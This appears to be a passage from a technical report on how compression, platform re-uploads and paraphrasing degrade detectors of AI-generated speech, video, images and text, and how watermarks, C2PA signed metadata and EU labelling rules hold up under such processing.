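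No such repair exists for changed words. Cleaning restored none of the texts with synonyms, because the replacements are ordinary English words with nothing to mark them as substitutes. Shill and Nandi also tried paraphrasing each text five times and scoring the paraphrases, hoping to bring all the texts into a common form. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81 even on previously unaltered texts, because paraphrasing removed the evidence the detector relies on.

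### Short texts

Truncating a text removes evidence, much as cropping an image does. Shportko and Verbitsky measured the separation between the Binoculars detector's scores for human and machine texts, on a scale where zero means identical distributions. The separation was 0.037 for 32 tokens and 0.284 for 512, and it levelled off between 256 and 512 tokens.

Shortening texts affects detectors differently. Shill and Nandi cut a sample of human and machine texts to 50 words and kept the thresholds from full-length texts. Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 72% to 32%, but it still flagged only 1% of human texts. Binoculars' results hardly changed. RADAR's detection rate rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts, so a threshold that had been safe for essays would wrongly flag most short exam answers or forum posts written by people.

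## Speech and video detectors after codecs and platform re-uploads

A phone call goes through more processing than most photographs or essays. The caller's phone suppresses background noise, a *codec* (a matched encoder and decoder) compresses the sound, the network may lose some of the data, and the codec rebuilds the sound at the other end. A detector of synthetic speech receives only the rebuilt sound. Video compression, unlike still-image compression, encodes most frames by reference to neighbouring frames.

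### What speech detectors measure

Many speech generators first produce a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is in each short slice of time, and then use a *vocoder* to turn it into a waveform. A spectrogram usually leaves out *phase*, the point each wave has reached in its cycle, so the vocoder has to fill it in, and the phase it produces can differ slightly from that of a real voice in a real room. Vocoders also leave faint irregularities in the fine detail of the spectrum, often at high frequencies, where speech is weak and listeners notice little.

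Two widely used detectors, RawNet2 and AASIST, analyse the raw waveform, so they can use phase as well as spectral detail. Others start from a spectrogram. The strongest recent detectors mostly build on large models such as XLS-R and WavLM, which learned general features of speech from huge sets of recordings, much as DINOv3 did from images.

### What codecs remove and add

A digital recording can hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so one with 16,000 samples a second, which is common in speech research, reaches 8,000 Hz. A traditional telephone line takes 8,000 samples a second and passes about 300 to 3,400 Hz, or 39% of the 8,000 Hz range. Converting the call back to 16,000 samples a second doesn't restore the missing frequencies, so the upper half of the range stays nearly empty and any vocoder trace above 3,400 Hz is lost.

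MP3 works more like JPEG. The encoder splits the sound into narrow frequency bands and rounds their values, most coarsely where louder sounds will hide the error. At low bit rates it usually drops the highest frequencies.

Codecs for calls, such as AMR on mobile networks, model the human voice. The encoder describes the throat and mouth as a filter and picks the filter's input sound from a stored list, and the decoder rebuilds the speech from this description. An uncompressed 16-bit recording at 16,000 samples a second uses 256 kilobits a second (kbit/s). The wideband version of AMR uses between 6.6 and 23 kbit/s, so the rebuilt waveform is only an approximation.

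A *neural codec* replaces the voice model with trained networks. An encoder network summarizes each slice of sound, and the codec finds the closest match in a learned list and sends only its position. A list of 1,024 entries needs 10 bits per position, so 50 slices a second use 0.5 kbit/s, a 512th of the uncompressed rate. A decoder network then generates a waveform to match the entries, much as JPEG AI does for pictures. Adding more lists improves quality, because each one encodes the error left by the previous list.

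Many speech generators now use the same decoders as neural audio codecs. A language model picks codebook entries, and the codec's decoder turns them into sound. A real person's compressed voice message and a cloned voice can therefore come out of the same network, as Xiao, Lux and colleagues point out in *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026).

### The ASVspoof 5 evaluation

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges in detecting synthetic speech. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the latest one. Its main test set contains 138,688 genuine utterances and 542,086 synthetic or converted ones. The genuine speech comes from volunteers who recorded audiobooks on their own equipment. The 16 types of fake in the test set do not appear in the training data. The test is two-sided because the organizers left some utterances uncompressed and passed each of the others, genuine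 or fake, through one of eleven codec or channel conditions.

Most speech researchers report the *equal error rate* (EER), the error rate at the threshold where a detector wrongly flags genuine recordings as often as it misses fakes. The best team had an EER of 2.59% when the rules allowed outside data and pretrained models, and 8.61% when they did not. The organizers' baseline detectors had EERs of 29% and 36%.

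The organizers' later paper, also titled *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), breaks the results down by channel. The hardest conditions were EnCodec, a neural codec, and MP3 followed by EnCodec. Codecs that work at 8,000 samples a second came next, then ordinary codecs at 16,000. In the organizers' scoring, a perfect detector gets 0 and one that passes everything as genuine gets 1. Among the better half of the entries that used outside data, the median score was 0.26 under EnCodec and below 0.2 in the other conditions.

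The winning entry had an EER of 2.59%, but with a threshold fixed beforehand instead of chosen on the test data, it passed every fake and its detection cost rose from 0.075 to 1.0. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning "genuine", so all of them were above the preset threshold of about −0.64. A simple rescaling of the scores recovers much of the lost performance.

Detectors have improved considerably since the challenge. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, ran their company's commercial detector on the whole test set without retraining it or adjusting its threshold. The table combines the organizers' codec settings with the detector's results.

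| Channel | Samples per second | Bit rate (kbit/s) | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 16,000 | – | 0.05% |
| MP3 | 16,000 | 45–256 | 0.03% |
| M4A | 16,000 | 16–128 | 0.11% |
| Opus | 16,000 | 6–30 | 0.14% |
| AMR | 16,000 | 6.6–23 | 0.17% |
| Speex | 16,000 | 5.8–34 | 0.04% |
| EnCodec | 16,000 | 1.5–24 | 0.28% |
| MP3, then EnCodec | 16,000 | varied | 0.35% |
| Opus | 8,000 | 4–20 | 0.29% |
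| AMR | 8,000 | 4.8–12 | 0.13% |
| Speex | 8,000 | 4–25 | 0.10% |
| Bluetooth or cable | 8,000 | varied | 0.10% |

EnCodec still raised the error rate five- to sevenfold, but the rate was very low to begin with. Overall, the detector wrongly flagged 219 genuine recordings (0.16%) and missed 302 fakes (0.06%). A good detector can therefore withstand every channel in ASVspoof 5, at least on recordings of people reading books aloud.

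With ordinary codecs, a speech detector's error rate can depend more on the type of fake than on the codec. The detector in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) had equal error rates of 2.9% to 4.5% across seven transmission codecs and 0.5% to 7.7% across the 16 types of fake.

### Neural codecs and genuine speech

Xiao and colleagues trained detectors on real recordings and on fakes from four codec-based generators, then compressed only the real recordings in the test set. One detector's EER rose from 10.7% to 22.1%, and another's from 10.0% to 20.7%.

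The rise depended on the detector's training data. The first detector's EER was 24.5% when the genuine speech had been compressed with EnCodec, 31.0% with Mimi and 17.8% with DAC. Generators that use these three codecs had supplied training fakes. With XCodec2, which no training generator used, the EER was 10.9%, almost the same as for uncompressed speech. The detector had evidently learned to treat traces of particular decoders as signs of a fake.

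Adding speech compressed with Mimi to the genuine training examples lowered the error on compressed genuine speech by about 11 points, but raised the error on fakes from a generator that uses Mimi by 7 points. When a real voice and a cloned one pass through the same decoder, a detector that ignores the decoder's traces has one less way to tell them apart.

Neural codecs can also hide fakes. In *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) compressed only the genuine speech, then only the fakes. At low bit rates, DAC and EnCodec mainly made genuine speech look fake to the detector AASIST, while X-Codec mainly made fakes look genuine. When DAC compressed both classes to 0.5 kbit/s, RawNet2 had an EER of 26% and AASIST had an EER of 63%, which is worse than guessing.

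In another experiment, the researchers changed the codec instead of the detector. They added trainable parts to DAC, equal to 1.75% of its size, and trained them to preserve what AASIST measures. At 0.5 kbit/s, AASIST's EER fell to 14%, and RawNet2's fell to 13% even though RawNet2 was not used in the training.

The largest comparison is by Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*. They passed genuine and fake speech from three collections through seven neural codecs, and separately through MP3, AAC or Opus at four bit rates. The table shows the EER of one of their seven detectors, XLS-R-2B.

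| Collection | Uncompressed | Ordinary codec, 96 kbit/s | 24 kbit/s | 12 kbit/s | Neural codecs, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 4.3% | 15.7% | 30.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 1.3% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 6.2% | 27.8% |
| FoR | 1.0% | 1.1% | 9.8% | 35.7% | 51.2% |

Ordinary compression at a high bit rate did almost no harm, and even 24 kbit/s did little on two of the collections. Neural codecs did far more harm on average. XLS-R-2B was trained on real speech rebuilt by neural codecs and labelled as fake, a common substitute for the output of proprietary generators. This made it very good at catching codec-based fakes, with an EER of 3.7% on one collection, compared with 24.3% for XLS-R-SLS, a detector without such training. On ASVspoof 2019, however, neural codecs raised the error of XLS-R-SLS only to 6.2%.

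Abdullah and colleagues conclude that training of this kind makes detectors more likely to flag real people's compressed speech. Xiao and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but their two detectors differed little on In-the-Wild (27.8% against 25.4%). Also, an EER does not measure how many genuine recordings a detector would flag at its original threshold.

Whether a recording counts as fake also depends partly on the definition. The ASVspoof organizers call speech fake if a text-to-speech or voice-conversion system produced it, so a codec alone does not make a recording fake. They note that neural noise removal may leave similar marks on genuine speech, and that the definition will need further discussion.

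### Real calls and clips from platforms

Laboratory tests usually apply one codec at a time, but call apps process speech in several steps. In *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) played genuine and synthetic speech into real calls on seven services, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram, and recorded what arrived at a second computer. The services suppressed noise, cancelled echoes, compressed the sound and lost some of it in transit, and the researchers did not know the services' settings. The collection contains about 600 hours of speech from 307 speakers and pairs recordings from before and after the call.

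A detector trained on the original recordings had an EER of 5.4% on originals and 13.8% on call recordings, ranging from 6.8% to 20.4% across services. A detector trained only on call recordings had an EER of 8.4% on them, so at least 5.4 points of the increase are regret. That detector did worse on the originals, at 9.6%.

In *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025), Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues staged bank calls for Microsoft with 80 participants, who used their own phones and a choice of voice generators. At a 1% false-positive rate, their best detector caught 88% of the synthetic voices that callers fed straight into the phone and 76% of those they played through a loudspeaker.

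In their results on ASVspoof 5 without the EnCodec conditions, the same detector had an EER of 3.8% but missed 34% of fakes at a 1% false-positive rate, so EER alone can be a poor guide to performance at low false-positive rates.

Clips posted online are harder still for detectors to classify. The organizers of ASVspoof 5 ran four of the leading entries on In-the-Wild, a collection of genuine and fake speech by public figures from social networks and video sites. The entries had EERs of 3% to 4% on a sample from the challenge and 7% to 15% on these clips. Selvarajan and colleagues cite a collection of social media audio in 14 languages on which eleven academic detectors had EERs of 40% to 50%. Such clips differ from training data in generator, language and recording conditions as well as in processing, so the effect of the platform cannot be isolated from these figures.

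There is little evidence on how often detectors flag real speech as fake, including speech from callers whose app uses a neural codec. Xue, Kim, Abdullah, Xiao and their colleagues report EERs rather than false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold, and Delgado and colleagues set the false-positive rate to 1% by design. Selvarajan and colleagues do count false alarms at a fixed threshold, but they don't give a separate rate for each codec, and their speech comes from audiobook readings rather than calls.

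### Compression between video frames

A video encoder stores some frames whole, much like JPEGs, and describes the others by reference to nearby frames. For each block of pixels in these other frames, it looks for a similar block in a nearby frame, then stores how far the block has moved and a rounded version of the remaining difference.

Video encoders often store a frame as rounded differences from an earlier one, which can erase evidence that exists only over time. Suppose a face-swapping program makes a patch of cheek flicker, so that the weight of one pattern in a block of pixels alternates between 40 and 42 from frame to frame. With a rounding step of 8, the encoder stores the first frame's 40 exactly. The next frame differs by 2, which rounds to zero, so the decoder shows 40 again and the flicker disappears. The encoder removes a real camera's frame-to-frame noise in the same way.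 A detector that relies on natural noise in genuine footage may instead be given fine texture copied from one frame to another.

Researchers often test video detectors at fixed compression levels, a practice that goes back to FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated face videos. FaceForensics++ provides each clip uncompressed and at two settings of the H.264 video format, 23 and 40. The quantization step size doubles every six points, from 9 at setting 23 to 64 at setting 40.

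Platforms rarely compress a whole video at a single setting. An encoder with a limited bit rate rounds more coarsely in fast scenes than in still ones, and it usually rounds more finely in frames it stores whole than in frames it stores by reference to others. A detector that samples a few frames may therefore score the same clip differently depending on which frames it samples.

Platforms also tend to store several versions of each upload and send viewers the one that suits their connection. A 640-by-360 version has a ninth as many pixels as a 1920-by-1080 one. The frame rate may change too. Converting from 60 frames a second to 30 drops every other frame, which doubles the movement between neighbouring frames. Converting from 24 to 30 can show every fourth frame twice, and a detector that measures motion would register each repeated frame as a brief freeze.

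The NTIRE 2026 robust deepfake detection challenge tested detectors on face images damaged in many ways. It used single images, so it did not cover compression between frames. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) reports 337 participants and 57 final submissions. Half of the images were real faces, and the other half came from programs that swap faces or transfer expressions. The organizers gave entrants 1,000 training images with noise, blur, JPEG compression, resizing and colour changes. The public test added rarer changes, such as black-and-white filters and a faint enlarged copy of the image laid over the original. A private test added two more unusual changes and another manipulation method.

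The winning team fine-tuned DINOv3 and scored an AUROC of 0.922 on the public test and 0.917 on the private one. Other teams' scores fell further, from 0.923 to 0.869 for the team with the highest public score and from 0.842 to 0.762 for the team in seventh place. Because the private test changed both the damage and the fakes, it is unclear how much each contributed to these losses. The ranking uses AUROC, which does not show how many damaged but genuine faces each detector would flag as fake.

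## Watermarks and signed metadata after ordinary processing

Ordinary processing can also damage the watermarks and signed metadata that AI providers add on purpose. Changing a single byte can make a signed record fail verification, while a good image watermark can survive heavy compression.

### How a signed record is tied to a file

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the main standard for signed metadata. Each signed record, called a *manifest*, contains statements about a file, such as which camera or AI system made it and how it was later edited.

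Suppose an image generator creates a picture and writes a manifest, which lists statements about the picture. The generator also computes a *hash* of the file, a short number that depends on every byte the hash covers. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing one byte gives an unrelated result. The generator adds the hash to the manifest, signs the manifest with a private key, and stores it in the file's metadata.

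Anyone can later check the file with a validator, which is software that uses the signer's public certificate to confirm that the manifest has not changed since signing. The validator then recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one. In its technical specification, C2PA (2026) calls this hash a *hard binding* because it matches only that exact file, so even a smaller copy of the picture has a different hash.

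C2PA (2025) stresses that Content Credentials, the public name for manifests, do not show whether the recorded statements are true, so a file that passes the check may still carry false ones. The hash also skips some bytes, including those of the manifest itself, and a signer may exclude others. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticizes this gap because someone could change an excluded date or location without causing the check to fail. The specification advises signers to cover such metadata where possible, and validators report any additional exclusions.

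### A missing record and a failed check

If a platform recompresses a signed picture and writes a new file without the old metadata, a validator finds no manifest. Many files never had one, so a missing manifest is no evidence for or against AI generation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes among the steps that remove manifests.

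If the platform recompresses the picture but copies the old metadata into the new file, the validator finds a genuine signature and a hash that no longer matches. The specification classes this as a failure. Software should not display the contents of such a manifest, and if it does, it must warn viewers not to attribute those contents to the signer. The failure shows that the file changed after signing but not whether the change mattered. Saving the picture once as a JPEG can produce the same error code as swapping a face in it.

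An editing program that supports the standard can avoid both outcomes. It checks the old manifest, lists the original as an *ingredient* of the new file, records that it resized or compressed the picture, and signs a new manifest with a new hash. The history stays complete only if every program along the way does this. If an ingredient has no manifest, the validator reports its provenance as unknown, which does not count as a failure.

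The standard also covers plain text, where the manifest can be a run of invisible characters. Changing one curly quotation mark to a straight one breaks the hash. The clean-up that Shill and Nandi used might remove the invisible characters, and the manifest with them, but leaving them in could cause false alarms in likelihood detectors.

### Which platforms keep the record

Washington Post reporters posted a clip from OpenAI's video generator Sora to eight platforms (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). All eight removed its Content Credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was not real, in a description that viewers had to open.

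Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, ran a broader test in September 2026. They made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools, and 15 of the files carried a machine-readable sign of their origin. They posted the files to four platforms and checked for automatic labels a day later.

| Platform | Uploads labelled as AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
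| YouTube | 5 of 8 |
| X | 7 of 17 |

They then downloaded the posted copies where the platforms allowed it. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools can detect. Google's tool looks for its SynthID watermark. TikTok consistently attached signed metadata recording its own AI label, and some YouTube downloads also contained C2PA data. A platform can therefore read a manifest, label the post and then discard the manifest, so a picture that someone downloads and posts elsewhere no longer has one.

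Platforms may also ignore intact marks. In March 2026, the audit in Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* found that LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the AI content posted there, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, attributes this partly to incompatible formats. IPTC maintains an older metadata field that can mark a picture as AI-generated. Instagram appeared to read that field but not C2PA manifests, and LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest could read OpenAI's manifests but not Google's, which followed a different version of the specification.

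These practices change quickly. IPTC reported that YouTube had labelled all of OpenAI's content in the March audit, but YouTube missed the one OpenAI video in the September test. Platforms also label ordinary posts less often than test uploads. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched for topics such as floods and war and found 43 deepfakes, of which 14 had a platform label. Some of the others may have lost their marks before anyone uploaded them.

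### Finding a lost record again

If someone stores a copy of the manifest online, software can use the picture's content to look for it. C2PA calls this link a *soft binding*. It can be either a watermark that carries an identifier or a *fingerprint*, a short numerical description of the picture that changes little when the file is compressed or resized.

The identifier of a C2PA manifest contains a 128-bit number, which fits in a watermark that stores 136 bits. A manifest recovered this way still describes the original file, so its hash won't match the processed copy. The specification therefore forbids using a soft binding as a hard one. A reader can still compare the copy with the recorded history, and *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) argues that a disagreement between them gives a reviewer a concrete reason to investigate.

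Fingerprints can also link a picture to the wrong record. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, warn that false matches increase as the database grows. If unrelated pictures match once in a billion comparisons, a picture with no record in a database of ten billion entries will still match about ten of them. Gowal and colleagues suggest storing fingerprints only for a limited time, or requiring both a watermark and a fingerprint match.

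### How an image watermark stores a message

In a simple watermark, the encoder gives each bit of a message its own secret pattern of +1s and −1s, scattered over thousands of pixels. It adds the pattern to the pixels' brightness values to store a 1 and subtracts it to store a 0. The decoder multiplies the pixels by the same pattern and averages the results. The picture's content is unrelated to the pattern, so it mostly averages out, leaving a value near +1 for a stored 1 or −1 for a stored 0.

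Suppose a 512-by-512-pixel picture carries 100 bits, with 2,500 pixels for each. If the picture's own brightness has a standard deviation of 10 levels, its contribution to each average has a standard deviation of 10/√2,500, or 0.2. The stored signal of 1 is five times as large, so the decoder misreads fewer than one bit in a million.

JPEG removes much of a pattern that changes from pixel to pixel. If a third of its strength remains, the signal is 1.7 standard deviations from zero and the decoder misreads about 5% of the bits. Cropping the picture to half its width and height leaves 625 pixels per bit, which doubles the noise. The decoder then misreads under 1% of bits if it has the crop's exact position in the original picture. If that position is off by even one pixel, the positive and negative products cancel and each decoded bit is random. Resizing also spoils the alignment until the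 decoder restores the original size, and shrinking permanently removes fine detail.

Reading a watermark's whole message is harder than detecting that the watermark is present. If each bit independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, a 100-bit message arrives intact less than 1% of the time. *Error correction* improves the odds by adding redundancy to the message. A 33-bit message stored once has an 18% chance of arriving intact. If the encoder stores it three times and the decoder takes a majority vote on each bit, the chance rises to 79%.

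To detect the watermark, the decoder only has to count how many bits match the expected message. If an unmarked picture's bits behave like coin flips, about 50 of the 100 match, and about 4 unmarked pictures in 100,000 reach 70 matches. The compressed picture, with about 95 matches, still passes a threshold of 70.

### SynthID-Image and its competitors

SynthID-Image replaces the fixed patterns with two neural networks. During training, one network adds a faint watermark to an image, a random step such as compression or cropping alters the result, and the other network is trained to detect the watermark. Training adjusts both networks so that the watermark stays detectable after processing without becoming visible. Google adds the watermark after an image has been generated, so the same system works with any generator. It has marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

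Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID-O, a version of SynthID available to partner companies, with seven published watermarks. They applied 30 ordinary transformations to 10,000 photographs and set each detector's threshold so that it flagged an average of 0.1% of unmarked pictures across the transformations at their strongest settings. The table shows the share of marked pictures that six of the detectors caught at those settings.

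| Watermark | Bits stored | Quality loss, such as compression | Colour changes | Spatial changes, such as cropping | Several changes combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 136 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| WAM | 32 | 99% | 84% | 76% | 56% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 256 | 100% | 100% | 52% | 31% |
| StegaStamp | 100 | 100% | 100% | 16% | 27% |
| TrustMark-Q | 100 | 100% | 99% | 26% | 21% |
| InvisMark | 100 | 76% | 70% | 50% | 7% |

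Most of these watermarks survive quality loss but not spatial changes, as the alignment problem would suggest. StegaStamp is also the most visible of them, so a strong watermark does not necessarily survive cropping. Under the combined changes, SynthID-O's decoder read only 89% of the message bits correctly without error correction, or about 14 errors in 136, but its separate detection score still identified 98% of the pictures.

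Google DeepMind tested its own system, and it used photographs rather than generated images. The false-positive rate is also an average over the 30 transformations, so a detector that flagged 3% of unmarked pictures after one of them and none after the other 29 would still meet the 0.1% target.

### Counting green words

The detector for the green-list scheme KGW converts its count of green tokens into a score that measures how far the count exceeds chance:

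z = (G − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))

G is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the text in tokens, and g is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The numerator is the excess over the expected count, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the count in unmarked text. A threshold of 4 flags about one unmarked text in 30,000. The table uses g = 0.5.

| Text | Tokens | Green tokens | Expected by chance | z |
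|---|---|---|---|---|
| As generated | 200 | 140 | 100 | 5.66 |
| After paraphrasing | 200 | 120 | 100 | 2.83 |
| Cropped to a quarter | 50 | 35 | 25 | 2.83 |

Both altered texts fall below the threshold. Paraphrasing lowered the share of green tokens from 70% to 60%, while cropping left the share at 70% but removed most of the sample. With g = 0.5 and a green share of p, the formula becomes z = 2(p − 0.5)√T, so a text with 70% green tokens needs 100 tokens to reach a z of 4, and a text with 60% needs 400. A z of 2.83 is still some evidence of a watermark, but lowering the threshold to 2.83 to catch both altered texts would also flag about one in 430 unmarked texts.

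Changing a token affects two comparisons, because the token also determines the green list for the next one. Perrone and Romano found that language models altered about 35% of the tokens when they rewrote their own text. If those changes were spread evenly, 42% of neighbouring pairs would remain unchanged. The green share in the example would fall to about 58%, and z to about 2.4.

Watermarks are also weaker in memorized passages and other predictable text, even before anyone edits it. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) uses a green list with 25% of the vocabulary in its main tests and a bias that multiplies the odds of a green token by about 4.5. If green tokens would otherwise have a 25% chance, the bias raises it to 60%. If the model is 99% sure of a word that is not green, the chance of a green token rises only from 1% to about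 4%.

A paraphrase can change any amount of a text's wording. *Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers* (2024) observes that, in the extreme case, it could restore the wording the model would have used without a watermark, and no detector could then find a mark in the words. An essay also gives a detector much less data than a photograph does, with a few hundred tokens instead of hundreds of thousands of pixels.

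### Results for SynthID-Text

Google's text watermark, SynthID-Text, chooses each token by a tournament instead of using a green list. The model draws several candidates, and a secret key gives each one random-looking values, called g-values. The candidates compete in rounds, and those with higher values tend to win. According to *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), the default is 30 rounds with two candidates in each. If each value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the winner of a pair has a 1 in 75% of cases, because it has a 0 only if both candidates do. The detector looks for an excess of high values. A round adds no signal if both candidates are the same token.

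Gemini tells users only whether it found the watermark, without a score, so *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) tested an open-source version of SynthID-Text. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) also tested an open-source version, whose detector can return "uncertain" as well as a firm verdict. The detector firmly identified only 59 watermarked texts (20%), and 58 of those were no longer firmly detected after paraphrasing. For KGW and a related scheme, Unigram, none of the texts detected before paraphrasing were detected afterward. The paper also cites an earlier study in which SynthID-Text's detection rate fell to 49.8% after paraphrasing and 23.2% after translation.

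These results show that paraphrasing can remove most of the evidence, but they are a poor guide to how well Google's own detector works, because the setup tested missed four fifths of the watermarked texts even when they were unaltered. It also flagged 5.4% of unmarked texts, an error that watermarking is supposed to prevent.

### When a watermark accuses the wrong person

A classifier's score for a student's essay depends on the writing, so grammar correction can raise it. A green-list watermark uses a key to choose the green tokens without regard to style, so correcting or translating an unmarked essay leaves its expected share of green tokens unchanged, and z averages about zero. Ordinary processing should therefore cause missed watermarks but very few false accusations. Signed records are even less likely to cause false accusations, because no compression program will produce a valid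 signature by accident.

The argument holds only if tokens behave like separate coin flips, and in repeated text they don't. Suppose an unmarked text repeats a phrase of 20 tokens ten times, as a form or a song might. In KGW the same pair of tokens always gives the same result, so the text contains 20 coin flips rather than 200. If 13 of the 20 tokens happen to be green, the detector counts 130 green tokens out of 200, and z is 4.24. About 13% of such texts would reach the threshold, compared with one in 30,000 ordinary texts. A detector can largely avoid this by counting each distinct pair of tokens only once.

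Gowal and colleagues note that the bits an image watermark decoder reads from unmarked pictures usually don't behave like fair coin flips, which can make false positives more common. For example, if the 100 bits came in 25 groups of four and the bits in each group always agreed, the chance that an unmarked picture matches at least 70 bits of a watermark would rise from 4 in 100,000 to about 2 in 100.

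They therefore set the threshold from a sample of unmarked pictures. For each new picture, they count how many sample pictures score at least as high, add one, and divide by the sample size plus one. A sample of 999 pictures can support a false-positive rate as low as 0.1%. But the error rate then depends on the sample, as it does for classifiers and probably for Google's SynthID-Text detector. A sample of ordinary photographs may not represent logos or black-and-white drawings. Gowal and colleagues advise including processed copies of the sample pictures.

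Searching a text repeatedly for a watermark also raises the risk of a false positive. *AliMark* (2026) marks sentences rather than single words to withstand paraphrasing, and it scores a text by the highest z across several attempts to read the mark. Each attempt gives an unmarked text another chance to exceed the threshold. With 20 independent attempts at a threshold of 4, the false-positive rate rises from one in 30,000 to about one in 1,600 unless the developer raises the threshold. Checking for several versions of a watermark has the same effect, and Gowal and colleagues expect several versions to be in use at once.

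A correctly detected watermark can also lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a student writes a 400-token essay and a watermarked model rewrites half of it while correcting the grammar. If 70% of the rewritten tokens and 50% of the others are green, the share for the whole essay is 60% and z is 4. The detector has correctly found AI-written words, but a teacher would be wrong to take the result as proof that a machine wrote the essay.

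Missing manifests could lead to a similar mistake. Camera makers have begun to sign photographs in the camera, starting with Leica in 2023. If viewers come to expect a signature on every real photograph, they may distrust genuine pictures that lost theirs during an upload.

### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way that is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The Act sets no minimum detection rate after compression or paraphrasing. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. AI tools that only assist with standard editing, or don't substantially alter the user's material, are exempt, so a simple grammar checker may not have to mark its corrections.

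A code of practice explains how providers can comply. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes it as voluntary. According to the law firm Freshfields, the code expects at least two layers of machine-readable marking when no single technique can meet all four requirements. The options include signed and time-stamped metadata and an invisible watermark, according to another law firm, PLMJ. Fingerprints and logs of generated content can support these marks but are not enough on their own. One mark can be enough in some cases, such as certain AI systems built into physical products.

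Combining a watermark with signed metadata suits images well, because the watermark may survive an upload that removes the metadata. The combination protects text less, because paraphrasing can weaken the watermark and copying can drop the metadata.

Article 50(2) applies to companies that provide AI systems, not to platforms that only host the results. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure but does not require them. The Commission's election guidelines recommend that labels stay attached when people reshare content. So even if a provider attaches both marks, as the code recommends, a platform can still remove the signed one during upload.

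## File formats and preprocessing as false clues in detector data

Unlike a watermark detector, a classifier can rely on differences that have nothing to do with generation. A *format shortcut* is a file property, such as whether an image is a JPEG or a PNG, that separates real from generated content in a data set but gives no information about who made the content. A detector that uses one can classify every test image from the same data set correctly and fail once a platform recompresses the images.

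### JPEG photographs and PNG fakes

Suppose a collection has equal numbers of photographs, all saved as JPEGs, and generated pictures, all saved as PNGs. A classifier that labels a picture real whenever it finds traces of JPEG compression would get every picture right. If the whole collection were saved as JPEGs, the classifier would label everything real, and its accuracy would drop to 50%. It would also label any photograph that had never been JPEG-compressed as generated. Converting the photographs to PNG would not remove the clue, because the copies keep the same pixels, including the marks left by JPEG's rounding. *BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026) had to exclude one set of generated pictures from its tests because the PNG files turned out to be former JPEGs.

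GenImage, a widely used collection, pairs about 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet with a similar number of pictures from eight generators. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the photographs are JPEGs, mostly at quality 96, while the generated pictures are uncompressed, and found a similar imbalance in five other collections. The problem is older than AI-generated images. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues, 2024) traces it to a 2013 warning about a collection of tampered photographs.

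To test whether detectors use the imbalance, Grommelt and colleagues trained a standard network, ResNet50, on GenImage and then compressed the generated test pictures. Even at quality 95, the detector began to classify many of them as real. But compression can also erase the generator's traces, so they then compressed photographs, using portraits stored as PNGs. A detector trained on pictures from the generator Midjourney correctly classified 80% of the uncompressed portraits, 95% at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. Photographs have no generator traces to lose, so the detector was probably using compression as a sign of authenticity. Compression might instead have removed some fine pattern that the detector mistook for a generator's, so the next experiment matters more.

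The detectors were retrained using only photographs saved at quality 96 and generated pictures compressed to the same quality. The table gives accuracy averaged over all pairs of training and test generators; guessing would score about 50%.

| Quality of test images | Trained on original GenImage | Trained with equal compression |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 53.9% | 67.2% |
| 80 | 50.6% | 59.4% |
| 60 | 50.6% | 55.1% |

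*Where Detectors Fail* (2026) describes compressing GenImage's generated images at quality 96 as established practice. Guillaro and colleagues ran published detectors on a corrected sample of 10,000 images, and several did no better than guessing, including NPR at 50.7%. They give no matching figures for the original files, and many of those detectors were trained on images from older generators, so the poor results can't be attributed to the correction alone.

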